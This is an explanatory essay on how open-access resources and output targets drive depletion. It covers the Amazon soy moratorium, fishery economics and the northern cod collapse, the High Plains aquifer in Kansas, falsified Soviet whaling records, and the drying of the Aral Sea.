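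ADM, Bunge and Cargill left the soy moratorium because they feared losing state tax incentives worth billions, according to Repórter Brasil, and most traders had withdrawn by early 2026. On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium had been legal but that states could deny tax incentives to companies that took part. O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026) reports that the court also ended the remaining cases, including Cade's. The ruling is unlikely to bring the agreement back. The traders' association welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, 2026).

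Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the moratorium to cause 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing over the next decade, plus or minus 0.67 million. That equals about 17 percent of all clearing in the Brazilian Amazon over the past decade. The forecast builds on Heilmayr and colleagues' estimate for 2006–2016, so it does not independently confirm that estimate. It also assumes that removing the moratorium will undo the effect of introducing it. The researchers also have a stake in the matter, because the environmental organisation WWF helped fund their work and its Brazilian branch took part in the court case in defence of the moratorium.

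Some of the group's findings suggest that soy farmers will not quickly clear more forest. Their farms contain only about 60,000 hectares of forest that they could legally clear, but 1.7 million hectares of land already eligible for new soy. Farmers inside the moratorium's area also received about the same price as nearby farmers outside it. The greater danger comes from ranchers and speculators, who can again hope to sell cleared land for soy. Outside soy farms, landowners could legally clear millions of hectares of forest suitable for soy. Another 28.7 million hectares lie in public forests with no designated use, which are especially vulnerable to illegal clearing.

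The data show no surge in clearing so far. Sá Pessoa reported in August 2026 that Amazon deforestation had fallen to its lowest level in a decade under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. That figure is weak evidence about the moratorium, because much of the clearing it covers took place before the traders left the moratorium. The first soy crop that farmers could plan entirely after the withdrawal was planted in the last months of 2026, and forest cleared this year may not carry soy for several seasons. Government enforcement may also be holding clearing down. Deforestation rose under the previous president, Jair Bolsonaro, whom critics accused of weakening environmental protection, even though the moratorium was in force throughout his term. If clearing stays low, the moratorium may have been unnecessary, or public enforcement may have taken its place.

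### Rules and mandates still to take effect

Foreign regulation could replace part of the traders' agreement. The EU's deforestation regulation, adopted in 2023, bars soy, palm oil and several other products from the European market if they come from land deforested after 2020. The EU has since weakened the regulation and delayed it twice, most recently in December 2025, when it moved the start for large and medium-sized companies to 30 December 2026. As of early December 2026, no company has had to comply, so any effect so far comes from companies preparing early.

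The regulation may also redirect trade more than it reduces clearing. Exporters could send Europe soy from old fields and sell the rest elsewhere, including to China, the largest buyer of Brazilian soy. The moratorium avoided this problem by covering nearly all buyers in the region. Trade penalties are another possible check. In June 2026 the US trade representative cited the Mato Grosso law in a decision supporting a 25 percent tariff on Brazil, arguing that removing private incentives to protect forest gives Brazilian exporters an unfair advantage.

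Indonesia's government is also increasing demand for palm oil by requiring a share of palm-based biodiesel in diesel fuel, much as the United States requires ethanol in petrol. It raised the share from 30 percent in 2020 to 40 percent in 2025 and has been working towards 50 percent. Gaveau and colleagues warned in 2022 that the programme could restart the expansion of plantations, particularly in the logged forests that the permit moratorium does not cover. The low clearing figure for 2021 predates the higher mandate, so it can't show whether permits and pledges would limit clearing under the extra demand. A sustained rise in planting on forest land would suggest that weak demand had limited clearing more than the rules had.

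## Fish stocks and groundwater that no one owns

Most fields at the edge of the Amazon have an owner or claimant whom courts can fine and whose crops traders can refuse to buy. Fish in the sea and water deep underground usually belong to nobody until someone brings them up. Where nobody rations them either, anyone can take them, and a fishing crew pays for its boat, fuel and labour but not for the fish. An unregulated fishery therefore resembles the paperclip machine more than any farm does.

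### Where fishing stops paying

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that overfishing happens because the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent here means the revenue left after paying for boats, fuel and labour. The Gordon–Schaefer model combines his argument with the biologist Milner Schaefer's equation for fish growth.

Let X be the stock in tonnes, K the largest stock the sea can feed, and r the rate at which a very small stock grows. Each year the stock grows by

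rX(1 − X/K).

A fish stock grows slowly when there are few fish to breed and when it is close to K, the largest stock the sea can support. It grows fastest at half of K. Crews fish for E boat-days a year, and each boat-day catches a fraction q of the stock X, so the yearly catch is qEX. Fish sell at price p, and a boat-day costs c.

One boat-day earns pqX. As long as that exceeds c, more boats join and the stock shrinks, which lowers everyone's catch. When a boat-day earns less than c, boats leave. The fishery settles where pqX = c, or

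X = c/(pq).

An example fishery, open to anyone, has a natural stock (K) of 1,000,000 tonnes, a growth rate (r) of 0.4, a fish price (p) of $1,000 per tonne, a cost (c) of $2,000 per unit of fishing effort, and a catchability (q) of 0.00001, which is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. The stock settles at c/(pq) = 2,000/(1,000 × 0.00001) = 200,000 tonnes, a fifth of its natural size. If costs halve, it settles at 100,000 tonnes. Neither r nor K appears in the formula, so at the same price, cost and catchability, a slow-growing species is fished down to the same level as a fast-growing one.

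A single owner would stop much earlier. To hold the stock steady, the catch must equal growth, which requires E = (r/q)(1 − X/K) boat-days. The yearly profit is then

(r/q)(pqX − c)(1 − X/K).

This is zero at X = c/(pq) and at X = K, and highest halfway between them. An owner who ignores interest would therefore keep 600,000 tonnes of fish in the sea.

| | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Boat-days | Yearly profit |
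|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access, $2,000 a boat-day | 200,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 | $0 |
| Open access, $1,000 a boat-day | 100,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | $0 |
| Sole owner, $2,000 a boat-day | 600,000 | 96,000 | 16,000 | $64 million |
| Sole owner, $1,000 a boat-day | 550,000 | 99,000 | 18,000 | $81 million |

The owner catches 50 percent more fish than the open-access fleet with half the effort. Halving the cost of fishing, c, makes the owner richer and barely changes the stock, but under open access it cuts the catch by 44 percent and leaves crews no better off. Doubling the price, p, has the same effect on the stock as halving c, and so do sonar or bigger nets that double q, the share of the stock caught per unit of effort. Cost does stop an open-access fleet from expanding, but the stock level at which it stops, c/(pq), moves towards zero as technology improves.

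A crew that foresees the depletion of a fish stock still has little reason to catch less. If a hundred similar boats fish the same water, a crew that leaves a tonne of fish to breed can expect about 1 percent of the benefit. Researchers have put AI agents into simulated fisheries with the same dilemma.

Even a body that sought only the largest total catch would spare many of the fish if it controlled the whole fishery and planned for the long run. The most it could catch every year is 100,000 tonnes, which requires a stock of 500,000 tonnes, so it would leave half the fish in the sea to breed. This restraint depends on the resource renewing itself, so it would not protect iron ore.

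Most people know the argument from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Gordon and another economist, Anthony Scott, usually get credit for the modern theory, but that William Lloyd made the same point in lectures in the 1830s. Karpoff (2021) objects that Hardin blamed free will in a world of limited capacity and so emphasised coercion, whereas Gordon and later economists looked at property rights. Either remedy can work in the model. A government quota of 96,000 tonnes would hold the stock at 600,000, just as an owner would, if someone enforced it and knew how many fish there were.

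### When an owner would choose extinction

An owner who can earn interest has another option, which is to sell the fish and bank the money. Suppose first that catching them costs nothing. One more tonne left in the sea adds r(1 − 2X/K) tonnes a year to growth, so the owner fishes the stock down until that return equals the interest rate i:

X = (K/2)(1 − i/r).

At 10 percent interest and r = 0.4, the owner keeps 375,000 tonnes. If i is as high as r, the owner keeps none.

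Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, set out two conditions under which extinction would be the most profitable policy even for a sole owner. The interest rate must be far enough above the population's maximum growth rate, and catching the last animals must still bring a profit. The fishery in the table fails the second condition, because a fish costs more to catch than it sells for once the stock falls below 200,000 tonnes. With the cost of fishing included, a sole owner would keep about 523,000 tonnes at 10 percent interest and 370,000 at 40 percent. An owner who gave no weight to future profit would fish the stock down to 200,000 tonnes, the same level as under open access.

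Large, slow-breeding animals are at more risk. Imagine an owner of 1,000 whales, each worth $10,000 after costs, in a population that grows by at most 4 percent a year. The best sustained harvest is ten whales, or $100,000 a year. Killing all of them brings in $10 million, which earns $700,000 a year at 7 percent. This assumes that buyers would take 1,000 whales at once without the price falling, but the gap is wide enough to survive a large discount. Clark applied the reasoning to blue whales. (Soviet whalers worked to output quotas, so their incentives were different.)

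Slow growth alone does not necessarily lead to extinction. It did in an earlier model, but Sinn (1982) showed that adding a postulate of Gordon's reverses the result, so that even a species with very low growth potential should survive. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that when a species cannot survive below some minimum number and its stock is small enough to begin with, wiping it out can be the most profitable choice at any interest rate. An owner who takes over after years of open access may therefore have no financial reason to rebuild the stock.

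### Northern cod

In the model, an open-access fleet is limited only because fish become harder to catch as they become scarce. Fish that gather in shoals may stay easy to catch. Suppose a boat-day catches 10(X/K)^b tonnes. With b = 1, as in the original model, fishing stops being profitable when the stock falls to 200,000 tonnes. With b = 0.5, the catch per boat-day falls more slowly than the stock, and fishing stays profitable until the stock falls to 40,000 tonnes. With b = 0.2, it stays profitable down to 320 tonnes. If the catch per boat-day doesn't fall at all, fishing stays profitable until the last shoal is gone. Clark and Mangel used the surface tuna fishery to show that when fish gather in this way, catch rates can stop reflecting the size of the stock, and sudden collapse can follow.

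The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, which once supported one of the world's great fisheries, collapsed in this way. Research vessels towed nets through the area each year, and *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* compares their catches between 1981 and 1992. Catches under 100 kilograms rose from 76 to 97 percent of tows, while catches of 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 percent. Catches above 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent of tows until 1992 and then fell to zero, so a crew that knew where to find the dense shoals could fill its nets almost until the stock collapsed.

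Commercial catch rates for northern cod rose as the stock collapsed. A fleet that lands 100,000 tonnes takes a tenth of a million-tonne stock but half of a 200,000-tonne stock, so steady landings removed a growing share of the remaining fish. Canada was setting quotas by then, so the cod was not strictly an open-access resource. But government scientists used commercial catch rates to help estimate the stock, so the quotas were based partly on the same misleading signal that crews relied on.

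After reviewing the rival hypotheses, *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* concludes that excessive fishing was the only significant cause of the collapse. Some biologists think that cold water and a shortage of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, drove the cod south and crowded them together. That may explain why the cod were so easy to catch, but the fleet would still be responsible for catching too many.

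Canada imposed a moratorium on northern cod fishing in 1992. At the growth rate assumed in the model, a stock cut to 2 percent of its natural size would recover to 50 percent in about ten years if no one fished it. Northern cod took far longer. According to the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), the stock is now in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the moratorium and has more spawning fish, by weight, than any other cod stock in the world. The government has raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, a month after opening the recreational fishery seven days a week. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, doubts that the stock can sustain this much fishing in the long term.

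### How many stocks are overfished

FAO counts a stock as overfished when it is too small to produce its largest sustainable catch. In the model, that means less than 500,000 tonnes, so an overfished stock may be far from extinct. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) gives FAO's latest figures, which cover about 70 percent of the world's fisheries. The share of stocks fished sustainably has fallen from 64.5 percent in the previous report to 62.4 percent, a new low, and the other 37.6 percent are overfished. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026) attributes part of the fall to a change of method.

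Sustainable stocks make up a larger share of landings than of the total number of stocks. World Fishing reported that they provided 77.2 percent of landings in FAO's 2025 review. The model predicts some of this gap, since a depleted stock yields less.

Regional differences suggest that rationing works. Atieno reports from the same review that over 85 percent of stocks are fished sustainably off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, around Australia and New Zealand, and in the Antarctic. Off north-west Africa, more than half of stocks are overfished, with little sign of recovery, and the Mediterranean and Black Sea are in worse shape. The well-managed regions are mostly rich or remote, which may account for some of the difference. But if prices and fishing costs alone determined how much fleets caught, rich countries with powerful boats should have the most depleted stocks.

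Ownership has let output grow in fish farming. Fish farmers own their animals, so they have good reason to keep enough of them to breed. They now produce more than 100 million tonnes of fish and other aquatic animals a year.

### The High Plains aquifer

Groundwater raises the same difficulty, with the difference that it may take centuries to renew. The High Plains aquifer is a body of water-bearing rock under parts of eight American states, from South Dakota to Texas. USGS's *Water-Level and Recoverable Water in Storage Changes, High Plains Aquifer*, a survey by the federal government's geologists, gives its extent as 111.8 million acres. Farmers irrigated 2.1 million of those acres in 1949 and 15.8 million by 2005. Over roughly the same period, irrigation pumping rose from 4 million to more than 19 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot and is about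 1,230 cubic metres.)

The aquifer held about 3.2 billion acre-feet of recoverable water before large-scale pumping began around 1950. By 2019 it had lost 286 million acre-feet, or about 9 percent. That is far from unbounded capture, but the loss is very uneven. Texas accounts for 59 percent of it. The water-bearing layer has thinned by at least half under 5.7 percent of the aquifer's area, while its thickness has changed by less than 10 percent under nearly three-quarters of the area. Water moves through the rock too slowly for Nebraska's plentiful supply to replenish Texas's, so farmers depend on the water their own wells can reach.

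Neighbouring wells share water, so when one farmer pumps less, the neighbours can pump some of what was saved. Kansas has tried to control pumping since 1945, when a new law gave each irrigator a right to a set amount of water a year and ranked the rights by age. Local districts later gained the power to close areas to new permits (Lindamood and Sampson, 2026, *Groundwater Regulation and Land Market Outcomes in Irrigated Agriculture*). Newcomers cannot simply drill, so access is not fully open. But the existing rights allow more pumping than rain replaces, and nobody charges for the water pumped within them.

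The rising cost of pumping has only weakly limited groundwater use. *Assessing the water woes of western Kansas* (Buchanan, 2026) describes a well where the water was 95 feet down in 1966 and 157 feet down in January 2026. Lifting an acre-foot of water by one foot takes about 1 kilowatt-hour. If the pump is 60 percent efficient and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 62 feet add about $11 to the cost of pumping an acre-foot, or $12 for an acre of maize that gets 14 inches of irrigation. That is less than 2 percent of the average revenue from an acre of American maize in 2025.

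Irrigation will stop before the rock is dry, because wells in a thin layer deliver water too slowly. *Unlocking aquifer sustainability through irrigator-driven groundwater conservation* (Orduña Alegría, Zipper and colleagues, 2024) reports that places with less than about 30 feet of saturated rock were never suitable for irrigated farming. HPWD, a groundwater district in north-west Texas, reports in *2026 Water Level Measurements are Complete* that an average of 51 feet remains, after a fall of 0.57 feet in the latest year. At that pace the average would reach 30 feet in about 37 years, and many wells would get there sooner.

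Recent levels have depended heavily on the weather. The Kansas Geological Survey's *Groundwater levels in the Kansas High Plains aquifer see first overall increase* reports a rise of about 0.2 feet in 2025, after five straight years of decline. Good rain helped refill the aquifer and reduced the need to pump. Since 1996, levels have fallen by an average of 0.57 feet a year, and by 1.66 feet a year in south-west Kansas, where they fell another 0.62 feet even in 2025.

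### Better nozzles, more pumping

In the late 1990s Kansas tried to save water by subsidising more efficient irrigation equipment. Many farmers there irrigate with a centre pivot, a long pipe on wheels that circles a well and sprays the crop. Hanging the nozzles just above the plants reduces the water lost to wind and evaporation, and public programmes paid up to 75 percent of the cost of converting. Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014), in *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?*, found that the conversion increased groundwater pumping.

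Pumping rose after farmers fitted dropped nozzles to their centre pivots, although the change should have reduced it slightly. An ordinary centre pivot delivers about 85 percent of its water usefully, and one with dropped nozzles about 90 percent, so the same crop needs 5.6 percent less pumping. But because more of the pumped water was useful, irrigation became more worthwhile. *Paradox on the plains* (Lin, 2013) explains that farmers extended irrigation to poorer soils and planted more valuable crops that need more water, such as maize and alfalfa. This rebound effect was larger than the original saving.

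*Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?* (Pfeiffer and Lin, 2010), an earlier version of the study, describes the method behind this result. Pfeiffer and Lin had annual pumping records from 1996 to 2005 for about 20,000 wells and other points of extraction. A simple comparison of farms could mislead, because farmers who already planned to grow maize may have been keener on the new nozzles. So they compared counties by how much subsidy money each received, controlling for the amount of farmland and for falling water levels. They assumed that the money affected crops and pumping only by spreading the nozzles, and acknowledge that they could not test this.

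The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. In the 2010 version, Pfeiffer and Lin estimate that converting another 3,300 acres in an average county would raise pumping by about 8,800 acre-feet, roughly three times all the water that 3,300 irrigated acres normally received. Other researchers had calculated that efficient equipment would reduce the water used on Kansas maize, though Pfeiffer and Lin object that this calculation leaves out crop switching.

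### The farmers who limited themselves

In 2013, irrigators in a 99-square-mile area of north-west Kansas called Sheridan 6 were the first in the state to use a law that lets local districts write their own binding limits. They agreed to use 55 inches of water per acre over five years, about 20 percent less than before, and could save water in a wet year for a dry one or trade their allowances within the area. Drysdale and Hendricks (2018), in *Adaptation to an irrigation water restriction imposed through local governance*, compared these irrigators with farmers whose water rights lay two to five miles outside the boundary, and estimated that the limit cut water use by 26 percent. Most of the cut came from putting less water on the same crops.

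Efficient irrigation now reduced water use, which the subsidies had failed to do. Orduña Alegría and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the reduction to efficient irrigation, including closer monitoring of soil moisture and better timing. Because total use was capped, a farmer who saved water on one field could no longer use all of it on another.

The water table under Sheridan 6 fell by 1.4 feet a year between 2002 and 2012, and by 0.6 feet a year over the next decade. That is 57 percent slower, although Orduña Alegría and colleagues put the improvement at about 65 percent. Cutting pumping by a quarter can slow the decline by more than half because rain and water from neighbouring rock replace part of what farmers pump. If 56 units flow in, the aquifer loses 44 when farmers pump 100 and 19 when they pump 75. The inflow will probably shrink as water levels adjust, so some of this gain may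 not last.

Farmers seem to have lost little money. In the first five years, maize growers in the area harvested about 1 percent less per acre than their neighbours and had 33 percent more cash left after variable costs, mainly because they spent less on pumping. The comparison uses only 31 growers' reports, 20 of them from inside the area. If it is right, many farmers had been pumping more than was profitable for them, so sharing the water with neighbours can't explain why they needed a rule to stop. Orduña Alegría and colleagues offer a different reason: farmers there used to aim for the highest possible yield and have increasingly turned to net income. Yield per acre is a ratio target, and pursuing it had led them to use more water than was profitable.

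Land prices don't show whether the limit made farms more valuable. Lindamood and Sampson found that irrigated land inside the area sold for 20 to 22 percent more than similar land outside, but they attributed this to better land and had data on only five sales after the limit began. In another part of Kansas, where the state imposed cuts of about the same overall size, land values appear to have fallen by about 32 percent, though this estimate also relies on little data.

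The Sheridan farmers had advantages that most users of a shared resource lack. There were few of them and they could see the water table dropping. Kansas already required a meter on every well, with stiff penalties for cheating, and the state could have imposed harsher cuts if they had done nothing. Other areas of western Kansas have tried to copy the scheme, but water use fell by a statistically significant amount in only one of them. Estimates of the cut needed to stabilise the aquifer in western Kansas range from 21 to 80 percent. The Sheridan farmers have voted twice to renew their limit at its original level, most recently until 2027, while the water table has continued to fall.

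## Soviet whaling and cotton under output quotas

Fishing crews and irrigators sell what they take, so fuel costs can stop them even where the fish or water is free. In the Soviet Union, the state bought the fuel and ships and rewarded managers and crews for the quantity they produced. Soviet whaling and cotton growing therefore come close to having total output as their target.

### How the plan rewarded tonnes

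The state planning committee, Gosplan, set five-year, annual and monthly production targets. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, use formerly secret reports and interviews with whalers and biologists to describe how these targets worked at sea. A crew that met its target earned a bonus of 25 percent of salary, which rose to 60 percent if the crew beat the target by 20 percent. Whaling was already among the best-paid work in the country. Captains who fell short risked demotion, and workers with poor ratings lost their place the next season. The fisheries ministry could announce record output without having to show a profit or find a use for everything it produced.

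The main target was gross output, the estimated weight of every whale caught. The ministry used the same measure for fishing, where it made sense because the product weighs about as much as the catch. But whalers discarded much of each whale. They often towed carcasses so far that the meat rotted, and they counted whales that they measured and then threw overboard intact. In 1961–62 the fleet of the factory ship *Sovetskaya Rossiya* recorded 142,000 tonnes of gross output but only about 39,000 tonnes of oil, meat, bone meal and liver. Some of the difference was water removed in processing rather than waste.

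Beating a target usually led to a higher one, which economists call the ratchet effect. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet beat its 1961–62 target of 128,500 tonnes by 10 percent. The ministry set the next target at 138,150 tonnes, close to what the fleet had just produced, and the fleet beat that by 11.5 percent. If a fleet beat its target by 10 percent every year and each new target equalled the previous year's output, its catch would grow by 61 percent in five years. In his memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, Berzin, a biologist who sailed with the fleets, recalls that nobody dared to miss the plan, and that those who met it were thanked and given a higher one. He also describes factory workers making metal shavings only because the plan included a figure for shavings as a by-product.

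The ratchet also gives people a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the choice as a trade-off between a bigger reward now and a harder target later. Take a crew that could beat its target by 20 percent this year, and suppose that the next target would equal this year's catch and then stay there. Its bonuses, as a percentage of salary, would be:

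| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the original target each year | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Beat it by 20%, then match that catch | 60 | 25 | 25 | 110 |
| Beat it by 20%, then fall short | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

In this example, the crew gains from holding back only if it expects to miss the higher target for at least two years. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, challenge the conventional view that the ratchet makes managers produce less than they could. Economists have also disputed whether planners used a ratchet at all. David Granick argued from Soviet statistics that they did not, but *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* disputes this with East German data in which targets did respond to performance. Some whaling fleets' targets closely followed the previous year's catch,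 while others had no obvious connection with it. *Sovetskaya Rossiya* beat its target by 36 percent in 1966–67, so its crew, at least, did not hold back for long.

### Half a million whales

Crews recorded each whale truthfully on a form called a "passport", which the rules required scientists to destroy after a few months. The biologist Dmitriy Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 of them. Researchers have used these forms and declassified industry reports to reconstruct most of the true catch. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, a third, to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling.

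| Species and region | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke, Antarctic | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Blue, Antarctic | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |

The fleets over-reported fin whales, probably because they needed legal catches to account for products made from protected species. Humpbacks made up the largest hidden catch in the Antarctic. Two fleets killed about 25,000 of them there between 1959 and 1961, and whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand soon closed for lack of whales. Right whales had not recovered from nineteenth-century whaling, so a few hundred kills did lasting damage. A 2011 estimate put the eastern North Pacific population at about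 30.

Scientists on the ships repeatedly warned the ministry. In 1967 they reported that blue, humpback and right whales were badly depleted and predicted the same for fin, sei and sperm whales. The ministry cut some targets as catches fell, but crews still could not meet them legally. In 1966, 73 percent of the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet's kills broke the international rules, and the fleet still missed its target.

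In 1968 the same fleet received two telegrams from Moscow at once, one objecting to the killing of undersized whales and the other suggesting adding 12,000 tonnes to the plan. Inspectors gave captains and harpooners strict warnings, and for three days the fleet caught nothing. It later went back to killing undersized whales and nursing mothers because it could not meet the target otherwise. Inspectors could stop the whaling within days, but the ministry would not accept the lost output.

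### How false reports defeated the treaty

The Soviet Union had signed the 1946 whaling convention, under which the International Whaling Commission limited catches, set minimum lengths and protected some species. Each country reported its own catches, and each fleet carried an inspector from its own government. Soviet inspectors worked for the ministry responsible for meeting the targets, and they shared in the crews' bonuses. On one fleet in 1968, inspectors recorded 869 illegal kills but imposed only 91 fines, which averaged about 73 roubles for each person punished. A 25 percent bonus on a whaler's average basic salary of about 3,600 roubles a year was worth about 900 roubles.

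During each voyage an inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling rewrote the catch records for foreign readers. They deleted calves and protected species or replaced them with legal whales. They might record an undersized fin whale as a sei whale of legal length.

The false figures also led the IWC to make a harmful rule. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales but reported mostly males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, which encouraged whalers to hunt the females they had already depleted.

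Other governments suspected cheating, but probably didn't know how extensive it was. Soviet fleets returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but claimed to have found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. The convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. Norwegian whalers discussed the matter among themselves in 1960, but nobody raised it at the IWC for fear that the Soviet Union would withdraw from any agreement.

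### Observers on the ships

Norway proposed putting international observers on factory ships in the mid-1950s. Soviet officials had good reason to resist, since figures presented at a Moscow meeting in 1961 showed that 60 percent of the Soviet Antarctic catch broke the rules. They first insisted that observers come only from communist countries, and later said they would agree only if they got a larger share of the catch. Japan also helped delay the scheme, which did not begin until 1972.

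Large-scale illegal whaling then ended, and depletion alone can't explain the timing. In 1971–72, just before the observers arrived, the Soviet fleets in the Antarctic took 2,134 "blue whale units" against a quota of fewer than 1,000. The IWC used this unit for most large whales, counting one blue whale as two fin whales or six sei whales. The fleets also killed 11,221 sperm whales, twice as many as three seasons earlier. There were still enough whales for extensive cheating, so outside inspection probably ended it.

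Inspection was far from perfect. *What's the catch?* notes that one observer could not watch the deck around the clock. The Soviet Union exchanged observers with Japan, which was buying Soviet whale meat, so the Japanese observers had a reason to ignore violations. Soviet officers sometimes invited them below for food and vodka for the half hour or so it took the crew to cut up an illegal whale. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year. On one fleet, crews recorded three small minke whales as two larger ones. They also invented catches, but kept the totals modest so that the ministry would not raise the next target. On this fleet, the ratchet had a clearer effect on reported catches than on actual kills.

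The legal hunt lasted longer. Four of the five remaining fleets stopped whaling between 1975 and 1979, as whales became scarce and some ships grew old. The IWC voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. The Soviet Union lodged an objection, which freed it from any legal duty to comply, but it stopped whaling in 1987 anyway. Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute the decision to the moratorium and the high cost of keeping the last fleet, while Inverse, a science magazine, credits pressure from environmentalists and Soviet citizens. The Soviet state collapsed four years after whaling stopped, so its collapse did not end the hunt. Cost mattered in the end, even though the fleets had operated for decades without needing to make a profit.

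### Whalers who sold at market prices

Whalers from market economies had depleted blue and humpback whales before the Soviet Union sent its first fleet to the Antarctic in 1946. Industrial whalers from all nations killed about 3 million whales in the twentieth century, according to ODU Magazine, so the Soviet share was a little under a fifth. Private companies in open water already had reason to catch whales before their rivals did, and a catch limit shared by all fleets made them race to fill it.

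Commercial fleets also resisted regulation. Dutch delegates rejected evidence that fin whales were declining and held up an agreement on national quotas. They eventually won a share of 900 blue whale units, although their fleet had caught only 615 the season before. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis ran a fleet through a company in Uruguay, which did not belong to the IWC, and the fleet hunted at prohibited times and places.

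Japanese companies filed false reports too. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared Soviet and Japanese catches of female sperm whales in the Southern Hemisphere before observers arrived. The true records of one Soviet fleet show that only 2.8 percent of 5,536 females reached the minimum legal length, while Japan reported that 98.5 percent of its 5,799 females did. Japanese firms paid their catcher crews larger bonuses for larger whales, so rewards for quantity also existed outside central planning.

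The timing of Soviet expansion shows the effect of the output quota more clearly. Between 1959 and 1963 the Soviet Union added five large fleets, as the evidence of depletion became hard to dispute. Britain and the Netherlands left Antarctic whaling soon afterwards, and Norway cut its fleets from seven to four. But Japan bought foreign fleets to obtain their catch quotas, so a company seeking profit could also expand while whales were disappearing.

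It is uncertain whether the Soviet fleets lost money. The whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen calculated that the Soviet Union spent 2.4 times as much producing whale oil in the early 1960s as it would have spent buying it. Ivashchenko and Clapham reject the comparison because it used falsified catch figures and because the state set its own prices. Some internal reports described the new fleets as profitable until the end of the decade. Profit-seeking owners might therefore have killed many of the same whales, though they would have had less reason to collect rotten carcasses.

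### Cotton and the Aral Sea

Farms in Soviet Central Asia had to deliver rising quotas of cotton, which planners called "white gold". The crop needed irrigation from the Amu Darya and Syr Darya, the two rivers that feed the Aral Sea. In 1939 the Uzbek party leader Usman Iusupov complained that the Amu Darya's water reached the sea "without benefit", according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*. Engineers built canals to divert the water, including the 850-mile Kara Kum Canal, begun in 1954. Education About Asia's *Asia’s Environments* (2021) reports that the share of irrigated land in the Turkmen republic rose by 123 percent and that nearly all the newly irrigated land grew cotton.

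Between 1913 and 1960, the rivers carried an average of about 120 cubic kilometres of water a year. Irrigation took 64 of these and the other 56 reached the sea, according to the World Bank's case study *Did the Desire for Cotton Self Sufficiency Lead to the Aral Sea*. By the mid-1980s, only 2 to 5 cubic kilometres a year arrived. If total flow had stayed the same, the share that never reached the sea would have risen from 53 percent to at least 96 percent. Drought may account for part of the change, and much of the diverted water leaked out of unlined canals before it reached a crop. Even so, diversion came close to taking all of the rivers' water. The sea was losing about 40 cubic kilometres a year to evaporation, roughly ten times what the rivers brought in.

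Soviet planners expected the Aral Sea to shrink. *Disaster by Design* (2012) describes a cost–benefit analysis that valued the sea's fishery at only a fraction of the cotton's value. Resilience's *What the Disappearing Aral Sea Tells Us about the Value of Water* reports that Alexei Yablokov, a Soviet parliamentarian, said he once had a map of Central Asia on his office wall with no Aral Sea on it.

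This calculation makes cotton a less pure example of a total target, because planners did compare the crop with another use of the water. But their comparison left out much of the damage. Resources' *The Disappearing Aral Sea* finds that they anticipated harm to the sea but not many of the other consequences. By the early 1980s, 20 of the sea's 24 native fish species had disappeared. In the river deltas, which had supplied grazing, reeds and game, only 38 of 173 animal species survived. The World Bank study suggests that a proper charge for water would have weighed against growing any cotton in Uzbekistan.

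Planners kept adding cotton land well into the 1980s despite further warnings. In 1975 a commission concluded that irrigation at the current rate would reduce the Aral Sea to a small, very salty remnant, according to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area*. The commission forecast a water level of 46.3 metres and a salinity of 1.8 percent for 1990, assuming that irrigation would become more efficient. It did not, and in 1990 the level was 38 metres and the salinity 3 percent.

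By 2007 the sea had shrunk to a tenth of its 1960 size. Micklin and Aladin report in *Reclaiming the Aral Sea* that the volume of its large southern part fell from 708 to 75 cubic kilometres, while its salt content rose from 14 to more than 100 grams per litre. The shallow eastern basin dried out completely in 2014. The small northern part has partly recovered because Kazakhstan built a dyke that keeps the Syr Darya's water from draining south.

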